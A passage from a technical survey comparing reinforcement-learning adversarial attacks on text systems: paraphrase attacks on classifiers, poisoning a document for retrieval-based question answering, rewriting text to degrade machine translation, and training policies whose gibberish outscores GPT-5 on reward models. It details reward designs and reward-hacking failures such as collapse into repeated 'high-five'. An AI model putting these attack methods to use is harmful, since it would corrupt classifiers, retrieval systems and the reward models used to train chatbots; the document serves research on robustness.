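Neither Zang and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues compared REINFORCE with PPO, so any expected benefit rests on how the algorithms work.

A value network would probably help SDM-Attack more than Learning to Attack. Fang and colleagues say the attack gets its signal from the final text, with no direct feedback on earlier steps. If a review changes label after eight replacements, REINFORCE gives credit to all eight word choices, including any that had no effect. A value network could learn which partly altered reviews are closer to changing label and credit the choices that led to them, but it would have to learn this from the same 2,500 texts. Fang and colleagues list unstable reinforcement-learning results among their attack's limitations, so comparing SDM-Attack with and without a value network would require several training runs of each version.

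Clipping could also save SDM-Attack queries during training, by letting it reuse each batch of attempts.

PPO looks like a poor fit for a per-sentence policy. A value network would have only a few dozen query results from one sentence to learn from, and a running average of recent returns would be a simpler baseline. Clipping could also slow the attack down. A substitute with 50 alternatives starts at a probability of about 0.02, and with ε = 0.2 the clipped objective stops rewarding an increase beyond 0.024 in the first round. Even if the attack drew that substitute successfully in each of 16 rounds and raised its probability to the limit each time, the probability would reach only about 0.37. Cautious updates help protect a large network over hundreds of rounds, but they make less sense for a table of probabilities that the attack will soon discard.

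ReGENT, the attack on retrieval-based question answering in *The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), does use PPO to train a word-substitution policy. In such a system, a retriever finds documents relevant to a question and a language model answers from them. The attacker adds one altered document to the collection. A fixed formula selects the position to change, and the policy selects a replacement word or keeps the original. The reward combines the document's gain in relevance, measured by a substitute retriever, with a language model's rating of how much the answer draws on the document. A penalty applies if the document drifts too far from the original.

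ReGENT succeeded on 40% to 47% of questions and changed 3% to 5% of the words. On factual questions, any incorrect answer counts as a success, so the attack is untargeted in practice. But the document contains a wrong answer before the policy edits it, and the edits mainly help the retriever find the document. Simply adding a sentence that states the wrong answer succeeded on 40 of 100 factual questions, against 45 for ReGENT with the same language model. Song and colleagues tested weaker versions of the substitute retriever and the reward, but they did not replace PPO with a simpler algorithm, so PPO's contribution is unknown here too.

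## A paraphrasing model whose reward is zero when a constraint fails

TPRL's reward adds a score for fooling the victim classifier to a score for keeping the meaning, so a paraphrase that reverses the meaning can still receive half the maximum. Roth and colleagues' 2024 system, which also trains a paraphrasing model to attack classifiers, prevents this by giving zero reward to any paraphrase that breaks one of five constraints, however thoroughly it fools the victim.

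The attack is untargeted and requires access to the victim's scores. In one example, the victim labels "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" as negative news, but labels the paraphrase "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" as neutral. The policy starts as Parrot, the T5-based paraphrasing tool that Kassem and Saad used to filter TPRL's candidates.

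### An earlier attempt with a weighted sum

*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) used REINFORCE to train a text generator to disguise spam. The reward was a weighted sum of the filter's probability for "not spam" and the similarity between the original and rewritten emails. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, nonsense that the filter rated 99% likely to be "not spam", with a similarity of 0.10, would earn 0.90. A faithful rewrite with a similarity of 0.95 that the filter still classified as spam would earn about 0.10.

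The generator did find such nonsense. Wong's filter ignored word order, and the generator learned to write strings of words from legitimate Enron business email, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda". In every experiment, its output collapsed into repeated tokens within one to four passes through the data. The more sensible rewrites from before the collapse raised the probability of "not spam", but not above 0.5, so the filter still classified them as spam.

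The weighted sum was one weakness of Wong's generator. The generator had also learned language only from emails cut to 30 tokens, and no KL penalty kept it near its starting point. Roth and colleagues changed the starting model, the penalty and the reward together, so their better results don't show how much the reward alone contributed.

### How the reward works

For an original text x with true label y and a paraphrase x′, the reward is:

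r = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V))

- **V** is the drop in the victim's probability for the true label, p(y|x) − p(y|x′).
- **δ** is 1 if the paraphrase passes every constraint and 0 if it fails any of them.
- **35** scales the drop, and **10** caps the result.

A valid paraphrase that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.85 gets a reward of 35 × 0.10 = 3.5. A valid paraphrase that raises the probability gets zero, the same as an invalid paraphrase.

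The reward reaches its cap of 10 once the victim's probability for the correct label drops by 10/35, or about 0.29. A fall from 0.99 to 0.70 therefore earns as much as a fall from 0.99 to 0.01, although with two labels only the second makes the victim wrong. The policy could have learned paraphrases that lower the victim's confidence without changing its prediction. The success rates below suggest that it mostly didn't, perhaps because wording that lowers the probability by 0.3 on one text often lowers it further on another.

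Training subtracts a baseline from the reward. The baseline for each training text is the average reward of 48 paraphrases that the policy writes for it at the end of every epoch. If the baseline for a review is 4, an invalid paraphrase scores 0 − 4 = −4 and becomes less likely, while one that earns the full 10 scores +6. If none of the 48 earned anything, the baseline is 0 and an invalid paraphrase affects the policy only through the KL penalty. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.79, when the minimum is 0.80, is then rewarded no differently from gibberish. With a reward this strict, the starting model must already write valid paraphrases, some of which lower the victim model's confidence in the correct label.

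The KL penalty is much weaker than TPRL's. Its weight is 0.4, twice TPRL's, but Roth and colleagues divide the log probabilities by the length of the paraphrase. If the trained policy makes every token 10% more likely than the original paraphraser did, the penalty is 0.4 × log 1.1 ≈ 0.04, out of a maximum reward of 10. For the same change in a 24-token paraphrase, the TPRL penalty would be about 0.46, out of a maximum reward of 1. The readability of the text therefore depends mainly on the constraints.

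### The five constraints

1. **Same label.** The paraphrase fails if an entailment classifier gives a probability of 0.2 or more that it contradicts the original.
2. **Similar meaning.** The cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings must be at least 0.8.
3. **Acceptable English.** A classifier trained to recognise well-formed sentences must give the paraphrase a probability of at least 0.5.
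4. **Similar length.** The two texts must be within 30 characters of each other.
5. **No added contrast phrase.** The paraphrase may not start or end with a linking phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless", unless the original does so too.

Roth and colleagues added the last two constraints by trial and error, after the policy had learned to write very short sentences and to soften a verdict with a contrast phrase. Both are simple checks on the text. The first three constraints depend on other neural networks. Roth and colleagues chose small ones to save time and memory, noting that larger ones would work better.

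Attacks are much easier without such checks, as the word-substitution policy in Chen and colleagues' RL-ATTACK shows. Its reward can include a weighted similarity score, but they set that weight to zero for the tests on whether one sentence follows from another, and they had no grammar constraint. One successful edit replaces the full stop after "people" with a "g", giving "peopleg". With so few limits on the edits, an untrained copy of the attacker cut the victim models' accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%, which left almost nothing for training to add. The trained attacker cut it to between 0.8% and 2.0%.

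### Success before and after training

Roth and colleagues tested the attack on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review extracts labelled positive or negative, and Financial PhraseBank, a set of financial-news fragments labelled positive, neutral or negative. They kept only texts of up to 32 tokens, which left 2,972 review extracts and 1,370 news fragments for training, and 359 extracts and 159 fragments for testing.

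At test time the policy writes 48 paraphrases of each text, and the attack succeeds if at least one of them passes every constraint and fools the victim. The method used to generate the paraphrases matters a great deal, so Roth and colleagues compared four. Sampling draws each token at random from the likely ones. Beam search builds 48 sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step. The other two methods are diverse versions of beam search, which split the 48 sentences into 6 groups for low diversity or 48 for high diversity and discourage the groups from choosing the same tokens.

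The table gives success rates for the plain paraphraser and for policies trained at two sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the paraphrases sampled during training more random.

| Texts | Paraphraser | Sampling | Beam search | Low-diversity beam search | High-diversity beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Plain | 30.6% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| | Trained at 0.85 | 41.8% | 85.5% | 43.2% | 66.0% |
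| | Trained at 1.15 | 46.8% | 85.5% | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| Financial news | Plain | 20.8% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 21.4% |
| | Trained at 0.85 | 72.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 76.1% |
| | Trained at 1.15 | 83.6% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

Beam search was the worst decoding method for the plain paraphraser but the best after training. Before training, the most probable paraphrases are close copies of the original, which rarely fool the classifier. Training makes paraphrases that do fool it more probable, and beam search then returns 48 of them. The rise from 14.5% to 85.5% therefore slightly overstates the effect of training, since an attacker with the plain paraphraser would choose a better method. Using the best method for each model, the rise is from 30.6% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 21.4% to 88.1% on financial news.

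Those are still very large gains. The plain and trained paraphrasers both had 48 attempts under the same constraints, a kind of comparison that Kassem and Saad's tests lacked, and the plain one did far worse. The exception is sampling on film reviews, where training added only 11 to 16 points.

Counting an attack as successful if any of 48 paraphrases works is a generous measure. With beam search, an average of 19.6 of the 48 worked on film reviews and 27.6 on financial news. An attacker who could submit only one, chosen at random, would succeed about 41% of the time on film reviews and 58% on financial news.

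### Two sets of figures for the same result

Roth and colleagues give beam search's highest success rates as 61.9% and 82.0% in their text but 85.5% and 88.1% in their table, and they don't explain the difference.

For test sets of 359 and 159 texts, no whole number of texts gives a rate that rounds to 61.9% or 82.0%; the nearest possible rates are 61.8% and 81.8%. Both figures fit the validation sets (227 of 367 texts and 137 of 167), but they could also be averages over several runs or left over from an earlier draft. The table's figures are probably the intended ones for the best run on the test set, because Roth and colleagues reuse them when comparing their attack with others. But if the lower figures are averages, a typical run on film reviews did far worse than the best one.

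*A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2022), a two-page version of the work, gives no success rates, so it doesn't settle the matter. It describes stopping training when performance on the test set fell, which lets the test set influence the model it is used to evaluate. The 2024 version corrects this flaw by using the validation set instead.

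### Question classification

A third test used questions sorted into six classes by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a location or a description. Roth and colleagues kept the settings that had worked best before (beam search and a temperature of 1.15) and averaged three runs instead of choosing the best. Success rose from 42.2% to 95.8% against a BERT classifier, and from 47.4% to 97.9% against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. This is stronger evidence that training works than the sentiment results, because it doesn't depend on a lucky run.

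It is weaker evidence that the paraphrases are valid. In one successful attack, the model rewrites "Where does one find Rider College?" as "How does one find Rider College?", which the victim classifies as a question about an abbreviation. That label is certainly wrong, but the original label, location, may no longer be right either. The first word of a question often determines its label, and changing that word leaves most of the sentence intact. The contradiction test is unlikely to help, since questions don't make claims that could contradict each other.

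### What the policy learned to exploit

Roth and colleagues list the behaviours they saw during training and illustrate them with versions of one negative review, "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". Some of the behaviours are legitimate, such as swapping synonyms or reordering phrases. The paper doesn't match each of the others to a constraint, but the thresholds show where each should fail. The review has 95 characters, so a paraphrase can have between 65 and 125.

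| Behaviour | Example | Constraint that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Very short sentence | "safe conduct." | length (52 characters too few) |
| Truncation | stops after "well-intentioned" | length (13 too few) |
| Ignoring grammar | "safe conduct ambitious well-intentioned bull's-eye" | length (15 too few) and acceptable English |
| Contrast phrases | adds "although" and "nonetheless" | contrast phrases |
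| Contradiction | "hit" instead of "fails to hit" | same label |
| Double negative | "fails to fail to hit" | same label |
| Padding | adds "and" six times | acceptable English |
| Repetition | repeats "entertainment bull's-eye" | acceptable English |
| Phone numbers | adds the same phone number twice | acceptable English or similar meaning |
| Odd symbols | puts symbols inside "conduct" | acceptable English or similar meaning |
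| Foreign words | "ambitieux et well-intentioned" | acceptable English, perhaps |
| Rhetorical question | adds "but why?" | none |
| Changed capitals or punctuation | "safe Conduct, however Ambitious" | none |

The length rule stops deletions much better than additions. The padding adds 24 characters, the repeated phrase adds 26, and the pair of phone numbers also adds 26, so all three fit within the limit of 30. Only the neural networks can reject them, and a policy that trains against a network for many epochs has many chances to find inputs that the network misjudges.

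Only one test screens out contradictions. "Hit the bull's-eye" and "fails to hit the bull's-eye" share most of their words, so their embeddings are probably similar. Maciąg (2024), in *Fast, fluent, fooling. Teaching machines to mislead text classifiers*, found that existing measures of meaning preservation handle negation and contradiction badly. Among other remedies, Maciąg proposes combining cosine similarity with an entailment model, much as Roth and colleagues do. Their limit of 0.2 is strict, since it can reject a paraphrase even when the entailment model rates a contradiction as unlikely.

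The trained policies still produced paraphrases that got around the constraints. One film review in the test set criticizes unlikable characters and "quirky hipness". All eight of the beam-search paraphrases that Roth and colleagues print for it end in "but there is something" or a shortened version of it. The fifth constraint checks for a contrast word at the very end of a paraphrase, so it misses this "but", which softens the verdict just as a final "nonetheless" would.

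In one financial news example, "will reduce a maximum of ten jobs" became "will also see success in reducing a maximum of 10 jobs". The two versions share most of their words and don't contradict each other, but this dataset's labels describe the likely effect on the share price, and an investor might reasonably read the second as better news. In a small human check, only 59% of the trained model's adversarial texts kept their original label.

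Phrases such as "see success in" recur across the output for a given text. Roth and colleagues think the policy has learned which phrases shift sentiment in many texts and inserts them, but they would have preferred paraphrases tailored to each original. Maciąg reports that learned paraphrasing attacks generally tend to settle on a narrow range of rewrites because their rewards don't encourage variety. The repetition makes the texts less useful for adversarial training, since a classifier trained on a thousand examples of "but there is something" mostly learns to ignore that phrase.

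### Variation between training runs

Roth and colleagues trained three policies with different random seeds for each combination of dataset, temperature and generation method, and reported the one that did best on the validation set. They call the variation between seeds substantial. When they later compared the methods' fluency and diversity, they used only the two most successful runs for each, to avoid including models that had "failed to train properly".

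Choosing the best of three runs hides such failures. If a third of all runs failed, independently of one another, all three would fail only once in 27 times, and the table would show a successful run in the other 26. An attacker can also train three policies and keep the best, so the best run is a fair measure of what the attack can do, though it is a poor guide to how one new run will perform.

The variation also makes the smaller differences in the table hard to interpret. On film reviews, raising the temperature cut the success rate of high-diversity beam search from 66.0% to 37.3% but raised the low-diversity version's from 43.2% to 57.7%. Roth and colleagues found no clear winner between the temperatures, and much of this pattern may be due to the seeds. Every trained policy beat the plain paraphraser in their significance tests (p < 0.01), but those tests resampled the test texts, which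 doesn't account for chance in training.

They suggest that a better baseline might reduce the variation, and name RELAX, which learns a baseline designed to make the gradient estimate less noisy. Their own baseline could add noise because the policy samples its training paraphrases, while the 48 that set the baseline come from whichever method will be used at test time. With beam search, the baseline is therefore based on the most probable paraphrases, which may perform quite differently from the average sampled one.

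They also list more stable training algorithms as future work, but they did not try PPO. Its clipping might have made training more stable, since such a weak KL penalty does little to restrain REINFORCE's updates. Comparing this system with TPRL would not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the two also differ in reward, starting model and number of attempts per text. PPO would not fix the gaps in the constraints either. "But there is something" would earn the same reward under either algorithm, and a policy that trained more reliably might produce it more often.

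## Rewriting text with GRPO to make machine translation fail

Roth and colleagues compared each paraphrase's reward with the average reward of 48 others for the same text. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adds a similar comparison to PPO. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a language model on mathematics problems. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a model to rewrite English texts so that translation systems translate them badly.

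### From PPO to GRPO

For each input, the policy writes a group of outputs, and each output i receives a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes four versions of one sentence. Their mean reward is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5:

| Rewrite | Reward | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
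| A | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| D | 1.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |

These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, which makes D more likely and A less likely. Every token in a rewrite gets the same advantage, so if a single idiom in D caused the bad translation, the ordinary words around it become more likely too.

GRPO doesn't need the value network that PPO uses, which is usually about as large as the policy. Shao and colleagues note that such a network is hard to train when only the finished output is rewarded, because it has to predict that reward at every token. They also subtract the KL penalty from the objective instead of from the reward.

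GRPO needs more samples than PPO, which can learn from one rewrite per sentence. Shao and colleagues drew 64 outputs per question and scored them with their own reward model, but an attacker needs the victim's answer for each output. With groups of eight and two translation systems as victims, each sentence requires 16 translations every time it comes up in training. Zogaj and colleagues don't report their group size, so the total number of training queries is unknown.

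If every output in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. This would happen constantly in a label-only attack that rarely succeeds. Translation quality is a graded score, so exact ties should be rare, but near-ties are also a problem. Rewards of 0.993, 0.999, 1.001 and 1.007 give exactly the same advantages as those in the table, although the differences between them may be only scoring noise.

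*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as one of two biases in GRPO. The other comes from dividing each output's contribution by its length. A bad output of 40 tokens is then penalized half as much per token as an equally bad one of 20, so bad outputs tend to grow longer. The paper proposes dropping both divisions, but Zogaj and colleagues keep them in their printed objective.

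### An attack with no label to flip

A translation system has no fixed list of labels, so an untargeted attack succeeds to the extent that it worsens the translation in any way. Zogaj and colleagues wanted texts that do this for testing, because current systems do so well on the standard test sets that the results barely distinguish good systems from better ones.

Damage to a translation is harder to measure than a change of label. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained a policy and a value network to replace individual tokens, with the relative fall in BLEU as the main reward. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human translation, in this case one of the original sentence. Changing the sentence's meaning therefore lowers the score even if the system translates the new sentence perfectly.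 To address this, they trained another network to stop the attack when the altered sentence no longer matched the human translation. On one Chinese–English system, the attack lowered BLEU from 41.2 to 33.7. A gradient-based search lowered it about as much, to 33.5, but human judges rated its texts lower for preserving meaning (3.2 out of 5, against 3.7 for the policy's texts).

Zogaj and colleagues use CometKiwi, a model that rates a translation by comparing it with its source, without a human translation. They call its scores, which range from 0 to 1, COMET. The source is the rewritten text, so a rewrite that changes the meaning can still be a fair test, unlike in an attack on a classifier.

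The policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, trained through a small set of added parameters. It is prompted to make each text harder to translate but still fluent, for example by using idioms, wordplay, ambiguity and nested clauses. The training texts are the English sources from WMT25, the 2025 edition of an annual translation competition. Two fairly small systems, NLLB and Helsinki, translate each rewrite into Italian.

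### Five reward terms

The reward is a weighted sum:

| Term | Weight | Value before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Translation difficulty | 1.0 | 5 × (score of the original − score of the rewrite), limited to between −2 and 2 |
| Similarity | 0.8 | +0.5 if the cosine similarity of the sentence embeddings is at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 |
| Acceptable English | 0.5 | a classifier's probability that the text is acceptable, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 |
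| Length | 0.4 | highest when the word count stays the same; −2 if it falls below half or rises above double |
| Grammar errors | 0.2 | 1 − 2 log(1 + e) for e errors found by the LanguageTool checker, but never below −2 |

Suppose a rewrite lowers COMET from 0.70 to 0.50, passes the similarity test, has an acceptability probability of 0.9 and contains no errors. Its reward is 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.0, plus the length term. Failing the similarity test would reduce the reward by 0.8, which a further fall of 0.16 in COMET would offset. One grammar error would reduce it by about 0.28, which a further fall of less than 0.06 would offset. The policy can therefore make up for failing any of these tests by lowering COMET further.

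In earlier versions, the similarity reward kept rising as the rewrite came closer to the original. This taught the model to change as little as possible, and training collapsed sooner. With the threshold, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.71 gets the same similarity reward as a near-copy, so the policy can rephrase more without losing reward for similarity.

Zogaj and colleagues trained four models that differ only in the difficulty score. The first uses COMET on NLLB's translations, the second uses COMET on Helsinki's, and the third uses the average of those two scores. The fourth uses Sentinel, which takes only a text and predicts how well systems will translate it.

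### How far translation quality fell

The model trained on the average did best. The table gives average COMET scores for the two systems, where a lower score means a worse translation:

| Source texts | Original | Rewritten by untrained Llama | Rewritten by trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT25 (used in training) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| WMT24 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| WMT23 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
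| WMT22 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| WMT21 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| WMT20 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| WMT19 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The policy clearly learned to rewrite text in a way that also works on new sentences. Quality fell by 0.20 to 0.22 on the six unseen sets, more than the 0.15 on the training texts. The older texts were easier to begin with, which probably left more room for quality to fall.

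It also didn't rely on language errors. On WMT25, LanguageTool found 1.4 errors per text in the rewrites and 3.5 in the originals, and the average length hardly changed. Untrained Llama made the texts more complicated and a third longer, with almost no effect on the translations.

The two translation systems seem to share weaknesses. Training against NLLB alone lowered Helsinki's score from 0.62 to 0.50, as much as training against Helsinki did. Training on the average of the two systems' scores lowered Helsinki's score further, to 0.46, and gave the lowest score for NLLB.

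The trained model's rewrites can change the meaning of the original. In a comment on Meghan's new brand, the model replaced "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" with "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk", which is closer to the opposite. The rewrite is still usable as a translation test, since a good system should be able to translate either sentence.

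The untrained model is a weak baseline because, like TPRL's plain paraphraser, it gets only one attempt at each text. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* that selection alone helps. When they had a language model write difficult texts, the translations averaged 81.9 out of 100 on a quality score, and the average fell to 73.9 when they kept only the hardest of every ten texts. Their own attack is a search in which the language model is given the translation of each version and revises the text over ten steps. Starting from existing texts, it lowered the same score from 89.8 to 67.5. Zogaj and colleagues compare their policy with neither method, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.48 overstates what training adds for an attacker who can make many attempts.

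### What human readers thought

The policy trained against COMET, so a lower COMET score could mean that it had learned to fool the metric. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) calls automatic translation metrics unreliable and vulnerable to reward hacking, and *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects failures of another metric, MetricX, that lead to reward hacking in training.

Zogaj and colleagues therefore asked ten native German speakers to rate texts and their translations from 1 to 100. NLLB translated the texts into German, which had played no part in training. The study used 50 source texts, with 300 ratings for each version:

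| | Original | Untrained Llama | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation quality | 56.5 | 57.6 | 41.3 |
| Naturalness | 67.1 | 64.4 | 60.0 |
| Grammar | 69.8 | 74.8 | 67.1 |

Translation quality fell by 15 points, so the policy did more than exploit COMET. Its rewrites also worked in a second target language. But the 50 texts came from WMT25, which the policy had trained on, and NLLB was one of the systems it had trained against. No human rated the rewrites of unseen texts.

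The readers also found the rewrites less natural than the originals, although the automatic judge, another copy of untrained Llama, had rated them as more natural (87 against 82). On all six unseen sets, the judge also rated the rewrites as less natural, by 11 points on WMT21.

The rewrites are probably harder to translate partly because they are awkward, though it would be surprising if awkwardness explained all of the fall in translation quality. Zogaj and colleagues argue that it isn't the only cause, for two reasons. Translation quality fell much further than naturalness or grammar did, and among the rewrites, less grammatical or natural texts didn't have significantly worse translations (correlations of 0.17 and 0.20). The second reason is weak because, with only 50 texts, a true correlation of about 0.4 would also fit the data. Among the original texts, the correlation between grammar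 and translation quality was 0.48.

### Training on Sentinel alone

Sentinel didn't work as a reward here, though it would take very little compute because the attacker never has to query a translation system. The policy lowered the Sentinel score from −1.56 to −2.01, further than any other model did, but average COMET rose to 0.66, slightly above the average for the original texts.

Sentinel gives long sentences low scores, so the policy learned to join whole posts into single sentences. A readability measure that counts long words per sentence rose from 3.5 to 21.6. In one case, the policy joined five short questions about telephone keypads with commas and added that zero is "a constant in an ever-changing landscape".

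Even a good estimator of this kind predicts difficulty only weakly. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, measured how well such estimates rank texts by the quality of their translations, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The best version of Sentinel scored 0.182, and counting the tokens scored 0.121. An estimator given only the text could have scored at most 0.224, because difficulty also depends on the system and the target language. A policy therefore has many ways to lower the estimate without making a text harder to translate.

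Another, simpler explanation may be that the policy was trained against the wrong estimator. Zogaj and colleagues list a checkpoint called "sentinel-ref-mqm" among their models. According to the model card for Perrella, Proietti and colleagues' *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024), this version takes human reference translations as input. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a separate version that takes source texts. If the list is accurate, the result is little evidence about the source-text version.

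A search with the source version of the estimator did find harder texts. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup et al., 2026) used the estimator's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, keeping 50 candidate texts at a time, and then repaired the fluency with a second search. A related metric, xCOMET, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. The search did not have to preserve meaning, and it turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

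The human ratings are less impressive. On a five-point scale, translation quality fell only from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error, while grammaticality fell from 4.0 to 2.4. The search was also slow. It took about 204 GPU-hours for 700 texts, or 17 minutes each.

### The collapse after step 2,000

All the results for the model trained on average COMET come from step 2,000 of its training. Zogaj and colleagues kept training, and the rewrites fell apart. The table follows one text, with the difficulty reward worked out from the scores they print:

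| Training step | Text | Average COMET | Difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "This will be the year that Guinness loses its cool. Cheers to that!" | 0.570 | – |
| 2,000 | "This'll be the year Guinness gets its mojo whacked. Raise a glass to that!" | 0.495 | 0.38 |
| 2,500 | "Bust a gut – this lowdown's the year Guinness goes flat – high-five to that!" | 0.355 | 1.08 |
| 3,000 | "High-five", seven times over | 0.265 | 1.53 |

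By step 3,500, the most common word pair in the rewrites was "high high", which appeared 1,965 times. The next was "high stake", which appeared 242 times.

Training went this way because the gain in reward outweighed the penalty. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the difficulty reward for the Guinness text rose by 1.15. The repeated phrase almost certainly fails the similarity test, but that lowers the reward by only 0.8. The group comparison doesn't prevent the repetition either, because it only compares versions of a single text. If a version with "high-five" scores higher than the other versions of the Guinness text, it gets a positive advantage, however many other texts already contain the phrase.

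A KL penalty measured from the original Llama might have slowed the drift, but the formula Zogaj and colleagues print measures the penalty from the policy that produced the latest samples. This may be a notation error, and they don't give the penalty's weight. If they trained with the formula as printed, nothing kept the model close to the original Llama.

They chose step 2,000 by tracking translation quality, grammar errors, naturalness, length, the number of distinct topics and the most common word pairs. It was the last point where translation quality had fallen a long way and the other measures still looked healthy. Soon afterwards, naturalness and the number of topics dropped steeply, and the texts grew far too long. The choice was a matter of judgement, and another run might collapse earlier or later.

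The rewrites had already become somewhat less varied by step 2,000. Their most common word pairs included "low key", "real deal" and "dead set", which each appeared 27 or 28 times. None of these was among the five most common pairs in the original texts. On the unseen WMT22 texts, the number of distinct topics fell from 375 to 320.

Sentinel scores could have served as a warning. Sentinel wasn't part of this model's reward, and it scored the seven high-fives as much easier to translate than the rewrite from step 2,000 (−0.17 against −0.95). This is only one text, but tracking a metric that the policy isn't trained on takes little effort.

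Zogaj and colleagues suggest that the overused phrases may point to real weaknesses in the translation systems, but they didn't follow this up. It seems likely for "low key" and "dead set", which a system can easily translate word for word, but a string of high-fives more likely shows a weakness in CometKiwi.

### Gibberish that reward models prefer

The collapsed model learned to produce nonsense even though four of its five reward terms discouraged this. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed such restraints. They attacked reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and are used by developers to train chatbots. The reward was only the attacked model's score, and the KL penalty was switched off. GRPO sampled eight answers to each prompt.

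A language model starts out writing sensible text, so training would mostly explore sensible text. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues put a fixed scrambling step between the policy and the victim. In one version, the attack replaces each token the policy writes using a random table drawn once before training, so the victim receives gibberish even when the policy writes a normal sentence. Training then teaches the policy to write tokens that score well after scrambling.

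The main victim was a Llama-based reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt:

| Answers | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Scrambled, before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled, after training | 43.8 | 100% |

All 800 of the policy's test answers scored higher than GPT-5's. Asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the policy produced fragments in several languages mixed with programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", and scored 43.75 against GPT-5's 30.63. Random tokens and the untrained policy's answers scored low, so the victim model does not give high scores to gibberish in general. Through training, the policy found particular strings that score far above sensible answers. Against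 a second reward model, built on Qwen, 93% of the answers succeeded.

A second kind of scrambling, which decodes the policy's token IDs with another model's vocabulary, succeeded 97.6% of the time against the Llama-based victim. These answers worked only at nearly full length. At 1,792 tokens, their average score was about 7, well below GPT-5's, and including the last 256 tokens raised it above 30.

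## How the reward signals compare

The attacks on reward models removed every constraint from the reward, and the policy produced gibberish. The attacks on classifiers all keep some constraint, but they combine it with the victim's score so differently that the same text can receive the maximum reward in one attack and zero in another.

### The same texts under five rewards

Suppose a two-label classifier assigns a probability of 0.90 to a review's true label. The table shows the reward each system would give to four altered versions of the review. MI is mutual implication, TPRL's measure of shared meaning.

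| Altered text | True-label probability | MI | TPRL | ReinforceBug | Learning to Attack | SDM-Attack | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful edit, label unchanged | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10 |
| Exact copy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaningless text | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| Faithful text that flips the label | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 33 | 0.70 | 1 | 10 |

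We assume that the first and last texts pass every constraint and that the meaningless one fails. For ReinforceBug, the last text has one changed word in 20, no language errors and a similarity of 0.85. The SDM-Attack figures exclude its penalties for lost fluency and similarity. When Learning to Attack has score access, it stops once the label flips, so it never uses its last two figures.

The scales differ, so only the gaps within a column matter.

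### Adding the scores or requiring every constraint

TPRL's rewards for the first three texts are too close together. The useful edit scores only 0.05 more than the exact copy and 0.08 more than the nonsense. Rewarding the copy is not a problem in itself, because subtracting a baseline removes any amount that all the texts share. With TPRL's KL weight of 0.2, the ideal policy would raise the odds of the useful edit over the copy by a factor of exp(0.05/0.2), or about 1.28. Training would therefore favour partial progress only slightly, although a faithful text that flips the label would gain a factor of about 4.5.

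Kassem and Saad list their single combined score as a limitation and suggest multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats confusion and similarity as separate goals. That could help, but someone would still have to decide how much change in meaning to allow.

Roth and colleagues make that decision in advance, in the design of their reward. The useful edit gets a reward 10 higher than both the copy and the nonsense, and no amount of damage to the victim's prediction can make up for a failed constraint. The drawback is that a near miss gets as low a reward as nonsense.

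One compromise, which none of these systems uses, would be to multiply the drop in probability by mutual implication. The four rewards would then be 0.24, 0, 0.09 and 0.63, which puts the useful edit well ahead of the nonsense without a sharp threshold. But a fluent text with a slightly different meaning could still score well, so a final check would be necessary.

ReinforceBug uses both approaches. It gives zero reward to any text that fails its checks, and rewards higher similarity and fewer errors only once the attack succeeds. Before that, a similarity of 0.61 earns the same reward as one of 0.99.

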